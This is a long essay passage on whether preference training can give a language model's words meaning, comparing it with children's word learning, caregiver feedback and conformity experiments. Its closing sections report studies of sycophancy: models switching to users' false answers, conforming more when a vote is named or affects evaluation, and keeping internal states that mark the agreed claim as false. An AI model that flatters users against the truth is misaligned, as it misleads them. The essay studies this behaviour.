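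The calculation doesn't show that perception is better evidence than what other people say. Three neighbours who contradicted the father would also bring the figure to 12 per cent, if each was right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent. Perception and action are especially valuable when people share a misconception, because a wax apple tastes of wax even if all the neighbours think it's real.

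A language model also has a second source of evidence, because its training text contains laboratory results, timetables and eyewitness reports, some of which contradict what raters believe. But this evidence is not enough if learning from approval penalises the model for using it, as it did on the ten questions that raters got wrong. The daughter who trusts her nose may also lose her father's approval, but she still benefits from being right because she doesn't bite into the wax.

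### What a defender can say in return

A baby's visual system favours the more likely causes of an image because systems that did so helped her ancestors survive. She inherited this connection with the world rather than earning it through her own encounters. Even Burge, who denies that natural selection explains accuracy, accepts that it produced the capacity to perceive. So inheriting a connection from others can't by itself disqualify a model. Cojocariu can reply that the baby's inherited system responds to things that are present now. A frog's fly detector stops firing when the fly leaves its field of view, but nothing comparable happens in a text-only model when a fly leaves the room. The difference in selection also remains unexplained, since the baby's ancestors faced predators and hunger, whereas a model in preference training faces only verdicts.

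A more troublesome reply is that a child can't learn from a burn alone which word is correct. An English visitor to Italy turns on a tap marked "C", expecting cold water, and scalds her hand. She learns from the scald that the water is hot, but not that "C" stands for *caldo*, the Italian word for hot. Italians use that word by convention and could have used a different sound. She can work out what "C" stands for only by combining the scald with what she knows about how Italians label taps.

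The wax apple raises the same difficulty. A child who bites into it learns that it isn't food, but "apple" might cover wax ones, just as "duck" covers the rubber one in her bath. She can't tell from the bite whether her father was wrong about the object or she was wrong about the word. The figure of 12 per cent depends on father and daughter already agreeing on what counts as a real apple. A critic can say, with Verheggen, that people determine what a word stands for and the world determines whether it applies. This is reasonable, but it means that other people's responses help determine meaning, so the critic can no longer say that approval merely interferes.

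The reply that most narrows the critic's claim is that people can mean something by a statement even when they can't find out whether it is mistaken. In 1900 nobody could check a statement about the far side of the moon, but people still made statements about it, and some were false. Reynolds distinguishes having states about the world from being able to correct them, so on this view a model could also have states about the world that it can't correct.

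A thought can be wrong even if the thinker has no way to find out. This answers a critic who might argue that representing the world requires being able to check one's thoughts against it, because a representation, unlike smoke as a sign of fire, must be able to be mistaken.

Dretske's and Millikan's theories offer the critic a better connection, because they hold that a state's content depends on why it survived. A burn is evidence that the stove is hot, but it also changes what the child does next time and so affects which habits she keeps. If such consequences shaped how she uses "hot", they are part of the history that gives the word its content. The calculation about apples describes only the evidence, so it can't show by itself that they did. The fact that children have eyes can't show this either, especially since children born blind learn words for things they have never seen.

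The critic therefore has to show three things. First, when caregivers approved of a false use of a word, children's perceptions or the results of their actions helped determine which use they kept. Second, this influence is part of what makes the word refer to apples or hot stoves, and not just a way of noticing mistakes about them. Third, nothing in a model's training does the same.

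## How much word learning depends on caregivers' feedback

The parity reply starts from the claim that adults' approval shapes how children learn to use many of their words. Psychologists have recorded parents and young children at home since the 1960s, so there is evidence about how often parents approve, what they approve of and how well children manage without approval. Most of this research concerns grammar, because linguists wanted to know how children learn that a sentence is ungrammatical. Much less of it concerns what words mean, and findings about grammar may not hold for meaning.

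### What parents approve of

The best-known study is a 1970 chapter by the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon. Brown's team had recorded three American children, whom they called Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents. Brown and Hanlon wanted to know whether approval could explain why the children's grammar improved. They listed the exchanges in which a parent approved, with replies such as "That's right" or "Very good", and those in which a parent disapproved, with replies such as "That's wrong" or "No". They then compared how grammatical the children's sentences were in the two lists. They concluded that there was not "even a shred of evidence" that approval depended on grammar (quoted in Seedhouse, 2010, *How Research Methodologies Influence Findings*).

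Approval depended instead on whether the child had said something true. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) gives an example from the same transcripts in which a child said, "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", and the adult answered, "That's right." Adam's sentence "And Walt Disney comes on Tuesday" was grammatical, but his mother told him he was wrong because the programme was on another day. Sarah's mother rejected a grammatical remark about "the animal farmhouse" because the building was a lighthouse. Brown and Hanlon found it mildly paradoxical that this upbringing usually produces an adult whose speech is "highly grammatical but not notably truthful".

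*Brown & Hanlon revisited* (Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman, 1984) confirmed the result in a larger group of 40 mothers and their children, with ten children at each age from two to five. The mothers' explicit approval and disapproval did not depend on the child's grammar, and they seemed to respond to what the child meant.

Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, studied four college-educated mothers talking with their two-year-olds. On average, the mothers explicitly approved of what the child had said in 15 per cent of their immediate replies and explicitly corrected it in 3 per cent. One mother never corrected her son. All of these approvals and corrections concerned the meaning or truth of the child's remark, except when one mother was pleased to hear "please". About half of all the mothers' replies just continued the conversation, and about a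 quarter asked the child to clarify something.

These studies partly support the parity reply, since parents do approve of what children say, and mostly when it is true. But parents judge what is true by their own beliefs. If Adam's mother had misread the television listings, she would presumably have corrected him when he was right. Parents and toddlers talk mostly about things in front of them, and parents seldom make mistakes about those, so the transcripts contain few cases in which the parent's belief is false. The transcripts therefore resemble the 90 questions on which the raters were right.

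### Corrections that do not use the word "no"

Seedhouse objects that Brown and Hanlon searched for a short list of expressions and so missed any correction that took another form. He reread a two-hour transcript from the 110 hours of recordings of Adam. In it Adam, aged three years and four months, asks, "did he took his pencil sharpener?" His mother repeats the question with "take" in place of "took", and a few turns later Adam asks, "did he take it?" Seedhouse counted an exchange as a successful correction only if an adult changed the grammar of Adam's sentence and Adam then adopted the change. He found five clear cases and one doubtful one. In 11 others an adult rephrased Adam's sentence and he gave no sign of noticing. The adults let the vast majority of his errors pass.

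This criticism does not affect the finding about truth. Seedhouse's explanation is that, to keep the conversation going, a parent has to respond to what the child means, so she addresses the content first. If she also corrects the grammar, she does so in passing, by including the right form in her answer.

Other researchers found similar corrections. Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found that mothers repeated two-year-olds' ungrammatical sentences more often than their grammatical ones. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two French. They suggested that rephrasing could work because the adult and the child mean the same thing but say it differently. A child who recognises this can infer that she has made a mistake and find it by comparing the two sentences.

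It is less certain that children do learn from this. Morgan and colleagues examined more than 9,000 occasions on which Adam, Eve or Sarah used a noun such as "dog" that needs "a", "the" or a similar word in front of it. The children left the article out nearly half the time. If rephrasing corrected them, they should have made fewer of these errors in the weeks after their parents rephrased more of them. But more rephrasing predicted lower accuracy later.

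The same data suggest a weakness in Seedhouse's count. A child who already uses the right and wrong forms about equally often will sometimes produce the right one shortly after a correction by chance. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing children who hear the same form in different ways. Seedhouse cites one by Matthew Saxton, in which children were much more willing to repeat the correct past tense of a verb if an adult supplied it in reply to their error than if they simply heard it. Rephrasing can affect what a child says next, but it's harder to show that rephrasing explains how children in ordinary families learn grammar.

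### From sentences to words

When a child points at something and names it, what she says is usually true only if she has used the right word. Brown and Hanlon found that parents' approval depends on whether a child's remark is true, which suggests that approval can help children more with learning names than with learning grammar. Demetras and colleagues give the example of a mother who hears "orange" and corrects it by replying, "That's an apple." Clark, in *Conversation et reformulation dans l'acquisition du langage*, adds that adults rephrase children's mistakes in word choice as well as in grammar and pronunciation.

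A child's longer remark can be true even if some of its words are wrong. The child who said "he a girl" about her mother used the wrong pronoun, but the adult approved the whole remark. Brown and Hanlon observed that a parent has to work out what the child is trying to say before judging whether it is true. A parent who is good at guessing what the child means may therefore approve sentences that contain the wrong words.

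Disapproval is ambiguous too. One of the two-year-olds said "orange juice", and his mother replied, "No. That one's not orange." He might have mistaken one drink for another or been using "orange" for the wrong things. Requests for clarification are even harder to interpret. Demetras and colleagues asked six judges to decide what had prompted each request, and the judges agreed reliably only when the child had mispronounced something, as in "evelator". The child, unlike the judges, knows what she meant, but she can't tell from "What?" which of her words caused the trouble.

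Parents also say "yes" much more often than "no". *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions* reports that in CHILDES, a large archive of conversations with children, "right", "correct" and "yes" outnumbered "wrong", "incorrect" and "no" by about 20 to 1. Perhaps the children were usually right, but generous approval would produce the same imbalance.

An invented example shows how much generosity matters. Suppose a child names 100 things and gets 80 of them right. Her mother explicitly approves one in five of the correct names and one in ten of the incorrect ones:

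approved and correct: 80 × 0.2 = 16

approved and incorrect: 20 × 0.1 = 2

An approved name is then correct 16 times out of 18, or about 89 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the child could already expect to be right 80 per cent of the time. Of the 82 names that get no approval, 64, or 78 per cent, are also correct, so she can learn almost nothing from her mother's silence. If the mother never approved an incorrect name, every approved name would be correct, but the child would still learn very little from silence.

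A robot called DeeChee had a similar problem. In *Interactive Language Learning by Robots*, people taught it words by talking to it as it babbled. When the robot detected praise such as "well done" or "good", it searched what it had just said for a syllable to store as a word. One teacher's praise led it to store "red", "green" and "cross", but also three syllables that were not words. The non-words came from errors in how the robot represented sounds and from overgenerous praise. DeeChee was learning only which sounds are words, and a child who must also learn what the words mean has more ways to misunderstand praise.

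These studies describe the feedback available to children, but they don't measure how many words children learn because of it. Looking at children who get very little feedback is a better way to find out whether children need it.

### Children who receive little feedback

In some communities, adults seldom talk to babies. According to *Grammar Is a System That Characterizes Talk in Interaction*, Warlpiri speakers in Australia and speakers of some Mayan languages do not regard infants as suitable conversation partners. The children still learn the language, though perhaps in a different way.

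In *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) analysed day-long recordings of ten children aged up to three in southern Mexico. People spoke directly to these children for less than four minutes an hour on average. Yet by rough measures, the children began to babble, say words and combine them at about the usual ages. In *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, Cristia and colleagues (2019) used observations of Tsimane' families in lowland Bolivia to estimate that people spent less than a minute of each daylight hour talking one-to-one with children under four.

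These figures measure speech, not approval. A Tseltal mother might respond to a child's word by smiling or by passing him the thing he named, and a count of minutes of speech would include neither. But people who say little to a child can't often tell him he is right. Feedback from other children may also be different. *Guidelines for Designing Social Robots as Second Language Tutors* describes evidence that adults tend to praise openly and correct mistakes by giving the right answer, while children seldom praise one another and tend to point out mistakes without correcting them. That pattern may not hold in every community.

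Children can also learn words from conversations they are not part of. Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan (2001), in *Learning Words through Overhearing*, taught new words to some two-year-olds directly and let others overhear an adult using the words with somebody else. Children aged two and a half learned object names and action verbs equally well in both conditions. Children a few months younger also learned the names by overhearing, though the results for verbs were less clear. The children who overheard a word did not have to say it, so no adult had to approve their use of it.

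Learning words by overhearing may be harder at home than in a laboratory lesson with a few new words. In *Talking to Children Matters*, Weisleder and Fernald (2013) recorded 29 infants in Spanish-speaking families in the United States. Infants whom adults spoke to more at 19 months had larger vocabularies at 24 months, but the amount of speech they overheard made no detectable difference. This is good evidence that conversation with adults helps, but weak evidence about approval, because an adult who talks more to a child also gives her more examples of words and more often names what the child is looking at.

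Eric Lenneberg described a more extreme case in *Understanding Language Without Ability to Speak* (1962). An eight-year-old boy had a condition from birth that prevented him from learning to speak, but he understood English and could follow complicated instructions. Nobody could have praised him for saying "cup" when he saw a cup. Adults could still have responded when he followed an instruction correctly, so he had not grown up without social feedback. But his case shows that a child can learn what words mean without the kind of lesson Skinner described.

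### Gestures that mothers hardly understood

Deaf children who cannot hear speech and never meet anyone who uses a sign language often invent gestures to communicate with their families. Researchers call these children home signers. Their gestures can develop into a system with regular ways of referring to things and showing who did what to whom. No adult has a correct version of the system to compare a child's gestures with.

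Adults might still shape a home sign system by responding when they understand and looking puzzled when they don't. Carrigan and Coppola (2017) tested this explanation in *Successful Communication Does Not Drive Language Development*. In Nicaragua, deaf adults who had used home sign all their lives described simple events in gestures, and their mothers tried to match each description to the right event. The mothers did worse than when one of their hearing children described the same events in Spanish.

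Carrigan and Coppola tested whether the gestures were unclear by showing them to deaf users of American Sign Language who had never met the home signers. These strangers understood the gestures better than the mothers did, so the gestures contained information the mothers missed. Relatives who had been younger when they first met the home signer understood more, but none understood as much as one would expect if they had helped to create the system.

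This is strong evidence against the view that a child's symbols become systematic because adults reward the ones they understand, but weaker evidence about what makes each gesture refer to something. Carrigan and Coppola tested the mothers decades after the gestures first appeared, and the task depended heavily on working out who did what in an event. A mother might not understand who was pushing whom and still know which gesture meant "eat". If her hungry child made that gesture and she gave him food, her response depended on what he had communicated. That is social feedback, even if she never thought about whether the gesture was correct.

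A defender can still say that every known child who learned to communicate had people who responded to them in some way. But nobody taught the home signers by approving correct signs and rejecting incorrect ones, because their families had no standard signs to teach. If the signers' gestures are nevertheless about food and people, a symbol can be about something without that kind of approval.

### Isolating one kind of feedback in a simulation

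The same parent praises, rephrases, asks questions and keeps the conversation going, so it's hard to tell which response produced which result. Withholding one of these responses from a child for years would be unethical. Several research groups have therefore used small language models as artificial learners.

*Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, by Nikolaus and Fourtassi, studies caregivers' requests for clarification. In an example from Fourtassi's *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (2026), a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver says "Hm?" and the child tries again with "I need some milk". Nikolaus and Fourtassi trained language models on speech to children, and trained a second model on real conversations to predict which utterances would make a caregiver ask for clarification. They then rewarded the language models for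 avoiding such utterances. The language models' sentences became more grammatical, but their scores on difficult grammar tests did not improve.

In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) extended this method to four kinds of caregiver response. They trained small language models on 100,000, one million or ten million words of caregivers' speech. For each kind of response, they trained a reward model to predict how a caregiver would react to a child's utterance, and used its predictions as the reward in further training. This is essentially preference training with caregivers in place of raters. Each language model then generated up to 10,000 utterances per run, and a program judged whether they were grammatical.

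The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that each rewarded model's utterances were grammatical, compared with a model that had only read caregivers' speech. It splits communicative feedback, one of the four kinds, into acknowledgements and requests for clarification.

| Response that supplied the reward | Example | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
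|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses the child's sentence pattern | "Mommy eats too", after "I eat" | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Caregiver does not need to ask for clarification | No "Huh?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Caregiver acknowledges the remark | "Okay" | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Caregiver responds warmly or approvingly | "That's amazing!" | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Caregiver's reply is close in meaning | A reply on the same topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

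The small gains from acknowledgement could easily be due to chance. Reusing the child's sentence pattern probably helped because competent speakers are more likely to echo a well-formed sentence. Replies that are close in meaning may have done harm because parents often rephrase a child's mistake while keeping her meaning, so the reward favoured some of the mistakes. However, that reward also led the model to use more content words, which Liu and colleagues connect with studies in which similar replies predicted growth in children's vocabulary. Such replies might therefore help children learn words even if they don't help with grammar.

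None of the four rewards reliably improved the models' performance on tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to two nearly identical sentences. Training may have changed what the models tended to say without teaching them new rules. Alternatively, the tests may cover the wrong kinds of error. Fourtassi reports that at least 40 per cent of children's errors are omissions of a required element, such as the "I" in "I need some milk", and the usual tests concentrate on other errors.

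The result for approval is what we would expect from Brown and Hanlon's study. If parents approve of true remarks whatever their grammar, a learner who seeks approval has no particular reason to become more grammatical. But the simulation also leaves out whether the remarks are true. Suppose a child says "that is a duck" once about a duck and once about a hen, and her father approves only the first time. The reward model gets the same sentence both times and no information about the bird, so the best it can do is predict a middling amount of approval. In this kind of simulation, a model can learn which sentences parents tend to like, but not when those sentences are true. For example, one of the trained models produced "there is an elephant" when there was nothing for the sentence to be about.

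Only one of these research groups set out to measure how fast a model learns words. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, paired an untrained student model with a trained teacher of the same design. The student read the first five tokens of a sentence and tried to complete it, and then the teacher completed the same sentence as a demonstration. Another model estimated how far into training each completion would normally appear. The reward was

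r = log(n̂ / n)

where n is the number of training steps the student has taken and n̂ is the estimated number at which a model would normally write that well. The reward is positive if a completion is ahead of the student's stage and negative if it is behind. After every three steps of ordinary next-token prediction, the student took one step of this interactive kind.

Ma and colleagues counted a word as learned when the student had made half of its eventual progress in predicting it. For common words in one of their two collections of text, they obtained these averages:

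| Training | Steps to learn a word (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction only | 870 |
| Prediction plus the student's own attempts | 790 |
| Prediction plus the teacher's demonstrations | 400 |
| Prediction plus both | 130 |

Scoring the student's own attempts made little difference in one collection and slowed learning slightly in the other. Adding demonstrations more than halved the learning time, and the combination was nearly seven times as fast as prediction alone. When the teacher avoided 40 chosen words, the student still learned them, but more slowly. By the end of training, all the students had vocabularies of about the same size.

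In this simulation, feedback affected how soon the model learned a word but not whether it learned it, and a score was much more useful alongside an example of what to say. Ma and colleagues warn against applying their results to people. The reward measured how advanced the writing was, not whether it was true, and "learning" a word meant predicting where it occurs in a text. A model could do that for "duck" without the word referring to ducks. Ma and colleagues also found that the student model's own attempts mattered less for nouns than for other words, and suggested that learning what concrete nouns mean requires contact with the world outside language.

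### If approval follows truth but is not necessary

The first step of the parity reply holds only in a weaker form. Parents do approve and correct, their approval mostly follows truth, and it probably affects how children use some words, but there is little evidence that it affects many. A defender of the reply could appeal to social interaction in general, which has better support, but much of what seems to help children in those interactions has no counterpart in a rating. For example, a parent who says "That's an apple" gives the child the right word, which is more like the text in a model's pretraining data than like a score.

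Children can learn words without approval, but approval may still help when they get it. If a mother's praise helped her daughter keep the word "duck", that praise is part of the word's selection history, even though another child learned "duck" by overhearing it. The Tseltal children, the boy who could not speak and the home signers show that something other than frequent approval of correct words can connect a word or gesture to the world. Whatever made that connection for them may also have helped make it for the child whose mother praised her.

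These studies do not establish that the other factor is perception, the answer critics would prefer. A child who learns a word by overhearing learns from what other people say to one another, much as a language model does when it reads. The child can usually also see what the speakers are talking about, and the studies of overhearing were not designed to separate the two sources. If children learn words mostly from other people's speech, a defender of models can give up the comparison with approval and rely on pretraining instead.

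The finding about truth helps the defender more, because it suggests that real parents approve much as the adult in Quine's lesson does. But raters may approve of different things than parents do.

Brown and Hanlon joked that adults are not notably truthful, even after years of approval for true remarks. Yet someone who falsely denies eating the biscuits is still talking about the biscuits, and the lie works only because her listeners know what the word means. A model that tells raters what they want to hear might likewise be saying false things about the world, rather than merely producing pleasing sentences. Anyone defending this view needs to explain what gave the model's words their meaning. The liar learned "biscuit" from people who mostly used it truthfully, usually when biscuits were present.

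## Whether children keep to the truth when others approve of a falsehood

When a girl correctly names a duck and her father says "Yes, a duck", he approves of a true remark. If she keeps using the word, nobody can tell whether she does so because the bird is a duck or because her father approved. These explanations predict different behaviour only when people around her endorse something false, as the raters did on ten of the 100 questions. Psychologists have set up such conflicts between truth and approval for children as young as 16 months. Researchers have set up similar conflicts for language models, and have also looked inside the models for signs that they still represent the approved statement as false.

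Experimenters rarely reward children for giving a false answer. Usually, other people say something false and the child decides whether to agree, so the approval in question is what she expects to get for agreeing.

### Toddlers who correct adults

Koenig and Echols (2003) showed 16-month-olds photographs of a chair, a duck, a cat, a ball and a shoe. The infants heard a name for each picture, and the names were either all right or all wrong. According to *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning*, the infants looked longer at a person who used wrong names, but not at an audio speaker that played them. They seem to have expected people in particular to get names right. Corriveau and Harris (2010), in *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments*, add that the infants often said the correct name instead of repeating the wrong one.

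A spoken denial is better evidence than a long look, which may show only surprise. Pea (1982), in *Origins of verbal logic*, found that children between two and three spontaneously corrected false statements and affirmed true ones. When a speaker said "That's a cat" about a dog, children of 30 and 36 months often answered "No", but they rarely did so when the name was right. Pea concluded that they already knew that statements have to correspond to reality. That may credit them with too much, since a child could say "No" only because she would have used a different word. Still, a child who had learned only to go along with adults would not contradict them.

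However, these experiments all use names, and the child learned "dog" from other people. When she rejects "cat", she may be judging the stranger's word by what her family says. Her denial shows that the approval of the person in front of her does not determine what she says, but it does not show how much earlier approval contributed to her sense of which word is correct.

Toddlers defer to adults more readily when the right answer is unclear. Corriveau and Harris describe an experiment in which Jaswal and Markman (2007) showed two-year-olds a picture of an animal that looked mostly like a fish but had some features of a bird. Children who saw only the picture said the animal lived in the water. When an adult called it a bird, children said it lived in a nest. Jaswal later found that two-year-olds with larger vocabularies changed their answers the most, so not knowing the words doesn't explain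 why the children deferred. An adult may well know better than a toddler what an odd-looking animal is, so deferring is sensible.

### Choosing whom to believe

Children also keep track of who has been right. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to two people, one of whom named familiar objects correctly and the other incorrectly. Both then named objects the children had never seen. Children who had consistently identified the reliable or unreliable person later preferred the accurate person's names for the new objects, which they could not check themselves. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) cite two other studies in which preschoolers used a person's past accuracy in this way.

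This ability would be useful to a model in preference training, but the basic method counts a rating the same whether or not the rater has been right in the past. Developers can give more weight to accurate raters, but then the developers choose whom to trust, rather than the model.

Children seldom accept a claim that contradicts what they have seen, even from someone with a good record. In another experiment that Corriveau and Harris describe, Clément, Koenig and Harris let children see the colour of an object before hiding it in a box. Two people then looked into the box and each named a wrong colour. Only 11 per cent of three-year-olds and 22 per cent of four-year-olds agreed with the person who had been reliable until then, and almost none agreed with the other.

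In Fusaro (2006), an experimenter made implausible claims to three- and four-year-olds, such as "fish live in trees", while a bystander silently showed approval or disapproval. Most of the children did not believe the claims, but 37 per cent accepted them when the bystander approved. So approval can lead some children to accept a claim that contradicts what they already know, at least when they cannot check it by looking.

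Children can also trust spoken claims more than these results suggest. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter misled three-year-olds about where she had hidden a sticker. Some heard her name the wrong place, and others saw her put an arrow on it. All of them looked in the wrong place at first. Those who had seen the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but those who had heard her kept looking where she said, even after finding nothing there.

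In *Going With the Flow* (Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris, 2009), several people indicated which object an unfamiliar name referred to, and one disagreed with the rest. Three- and four-year-olds also sided with the majority here. This is reasonable for names, because what most speakers call a thing largely determines what it is called. Judgements of length are a better test of whether children keep to the truth, because the length of a strip of board doesn't depend on what most people say.

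### Three strips and a bridge

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked adults to compare the lengths of lines after a group of his assistants had given the same wrong answer. The adults went along with the group about a third of the time. Corriveau and Harris adapted this experiment for three- and four-year-olds. Each child looked at three strips of foam board and said which was the big one. The longest measured between 15 and 30 centimetres, and the other two were 10 and 20 per cent shorter. On their own, the children were always right. They then watched a film in which three adults all pointed to one of the shorter strips, and the experimenter asked them again.

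In the first experiment, with 40 children, the three-year-olds followed the adults on 21 per cent of trials and the four-year-olds on 19 per cent. Children who made a mistake always chose the same short strip as the adults, never the other short one, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors.

The second experiment, with 40 different children, added a practical task after each judgement. A toy rabbit stood on one side of a river, and the sticker the child preferred lay on the other. The rabbit could fetch it only across a bridge, and only the longest strip would span the gap. When asked which strip was big, the children again followed the adults on about a quarter of the trials, and 22 of them did so at least once. But all 40 chose the longest strip for the bridge every time. They did not try out their bridges until the end of the session, so they could not have learned to ignore the adults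 from seeing a bridge collapse.

The bridge question came second and put the real strips beside a gap, which gave the children another look. This cannot fully explain why the adults' verdict did not affect which strip the children used, because the children had already judged the same strips correctly from pictures. Their agreement with the adults was not entirely for show, either. Children who had gone along were less likely to say that the adults were "not very good" at the task and more likely to misremember them as having been right.

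### Answering aloud and pointing in private

Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, replaced the adults with other four-year-olds. Four children from the same kindergarten sat in separate booths with picture books that seemed identical. Each left-hand page showed an animal family, with a large daddy, a middle-sized mummy and a small baby, and the right-hand page showed one of the three again. The children took turns saying which one it was. On some pages, one child's book showed a different animal from the others', and that child always answered last. The other three described their own books correctly, but to her they seemed to agree on something obviously false.

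In the first experiment, 18 of the 24 children in this position went along with the others at least once, and on average they did so on 37.5 per cent of the pages where the books differed. In the second, a lamp in the booth signalled whether each child should answer aloud or point silently, so that only the experimenter could see. The table compares the results with those of the bridge experiment.

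| Children | Who gave the false answer | Followed it when asked openly | Followed it in the other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 three-year-olds | Three adults on film | 29% of trials | 0%, choosing a strip for a bridge |
| 20 four-year-olds | Three adults on film | 23% | 0%, choosing a strip for a bridge |
| 18 four-year-olds | Three children in nearby booths | 31.5% | 9.3%, pointing privately |

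Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. In informational conformity, people take others' answer as evidence and change their minds. In social or normative conformity, they want to be accepted or to avoid a quarrel. About 70 per cent of the four-year-olds' conformity disappeared when their peers could not hear them, whereas children who had changed their minds would have given the same answer in private. Many of the children said aloud what they expected their peers to approve of, but kept their own belief about the animal and relied on it when they pointed.

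This bears on the objection that a learner rewarded for agreeing ends up with states that track agreement. A child who says "mummy" aloud and then points to daddy in a similar case has a state that tracks the picture, whatever her spoken answer tracks. An observer who recorded only her public answers would miss that state.

Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because the children answered with a word in public and a gesture in private. A child may repeat "mummy" simply because she has just heard it three times. The bridge experiment avoids this problem, since the children pointed in both settings, but it varied the purpose of the answer, not its privacy. The two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone. The peers may also have had a little influence in private, where children chose the majority's answer on 9.3 per cent of trials and the other wrong answer on 4.6 per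 cent.

Walker and Andrade (1996) reported that 85 per cent of three- to five-year-olds deferred to three classmates about the length of lines. But the youngest group had only two critical trials, and Corriveau and Harris doubt that the children understood the task.

Sun and Yu (2016) found in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* that private opinions can change too. Children rated how attractive faces were, saw ratings they believed came from other children, and rated the faces again half an hour later with no peers present. The 20 six-year-olds moved towards the group's ratings and the 21 five-year-olds did not, though the difference between the ages was only marginally significant. Another 37 six-year-olds still showed some shift the next day. Looking harder at a face can't show a child the correct rating, because there isn't one, so these children had less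 evidence to weigh against the group's view than children judging a picture book or a strip of board. Approval seems to affect children's private opinions more when they have nothing else to check.

### Models that accept a user's false claim

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. Researchers initially attributed it to preference training, because human raters and reward models tend to score an answer higher when it agrees with the user. If they were right, a sycophantic model resembles the four-year-old who says "mummy" to please the others.

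Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) challenge this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly when asked plainly. They then added a remark such as "I believe the answer is C", where C was a plausible wrong option. The models often switched to it, some far more often than others. In another comparison, where half of the suggestions were wrong and half were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent of the time.

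The models adopted the same wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a professor or a textbook than to the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's. But the user had more influence than an unnamed person who gave the same answer without support.

Shapira and colleagues also ran what amounts to a public and a private condition, telling the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. They checked that the models distinguished between the two with a side task in which the best choice depended on who received the answer. The user's false claim moved the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. By the standard Haun and Tomasello applied to children, this looks like informational conformity. The models seem to have treated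 the claim as evidence and given it too much weight.

However, the prompts in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would count towards the score. A model that relied on this statement had no incentive to please the user in either condition, so the prompts may have removed the incentive the experiment was meant to test.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) did find a gap between named and anonymous votes. Six somewhat older models voted on whether a group should display a banana or an apple. Each was given a private preference and told that other members preferred the other fruit. Four of the six followed the others more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. Naming the ballot alone hardly affected a fifth, GPT-5.1, but it conformed much more when the vote would affect a later evaluation. The vote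 had no right answer, and the preference came from the prompt, so the models had no belief of their own to hide. The study shows that models can respond to an audience, but not that they tell an audience something false while registering the truth.

Plausibility also affects whether models go along with others, as it did for the toddlers with the picture of the fish. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) offered six models a choice between two words after other participants had all chosen one of them. When both were words the model sometimes gave in open answers, one other participant shifted its choices by 22 percentage points on average, and ten shifted them by 49. When the pair included a word the paper classes as "far", no model shifted by more than 2 points.

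Approval may have contributed to models' sycophancy even if they treat a user's claim as evidence. The approval objection concerns why training kept a habit, and a habit that approval produced can operate when nobody is there to approve. A boy whose parents praised him for saying "thank you" may still say it when nobody can hear him. Ordinary preference training always involves a rater, so a model that agrees only when somebody is watching earns no more reward than one that agrees every time. Training could therefore have taught models to give users' claims too much weight without teaching them to check whether anyone is watching.

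### What the model's internal states show

A model may register things that its answers don't reveal, so some researchers have examined its activations, the numbers it computes in a series of stages, called layers, as it processes a text. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares replies that agree with a user's false claim to replies that agree with a true one. For example, the user says that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6, and the reply accepts the figure. The paper uses only facts that the model got right when asked neutrally, so that ignorance would not count as sycophancy.

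Their method takes a simple difference of averages:

w = average activation in replies that agree with a false claim − average activation in all other replies

Each new reply then gets a score for how strongly its activation points in the direction w. In a Qwen model with about 30 billion weights, activations in the early layers mostly reflected only whether the reply agreed with the user. By the middle layers, a reply that agreed with a false claim scored higher than one that agreed with a true claim more than 97 per cent of the time. Adding w to the model's activations made it accept more false claims but hardly changed how often it accepted true ones, so this direction affects the model's behaviour.

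This resembles the four-year-old's private answer, since the model can agree in the same words whether a claim is true or false while its internal state differs. But the researchers had constructed the examples, and without interference the model almost never accepted a false claim on such easy questions. The main result therefore shows that a model's internal state reflects false agreement in examples it is given. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a model accepts a false claim on its own, although Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the separation also holds in harder tests, including free conversations over several turns.

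The way a model comes to agree with a user may depend on what the user says. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, disabled or altered parts of models to find out which ones contribute to this. When the user states an opinion, a few components in the early layers pick it up, and it biases the model's later retrieval of an answer. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", different components suppress the correct answer the model has already given. The second case is closer to the child who says one thing and points to another, because there is a correct answer to suppress. In the first, the opinion interferes before the model settles on an answer, so the model may never reach the correct one.

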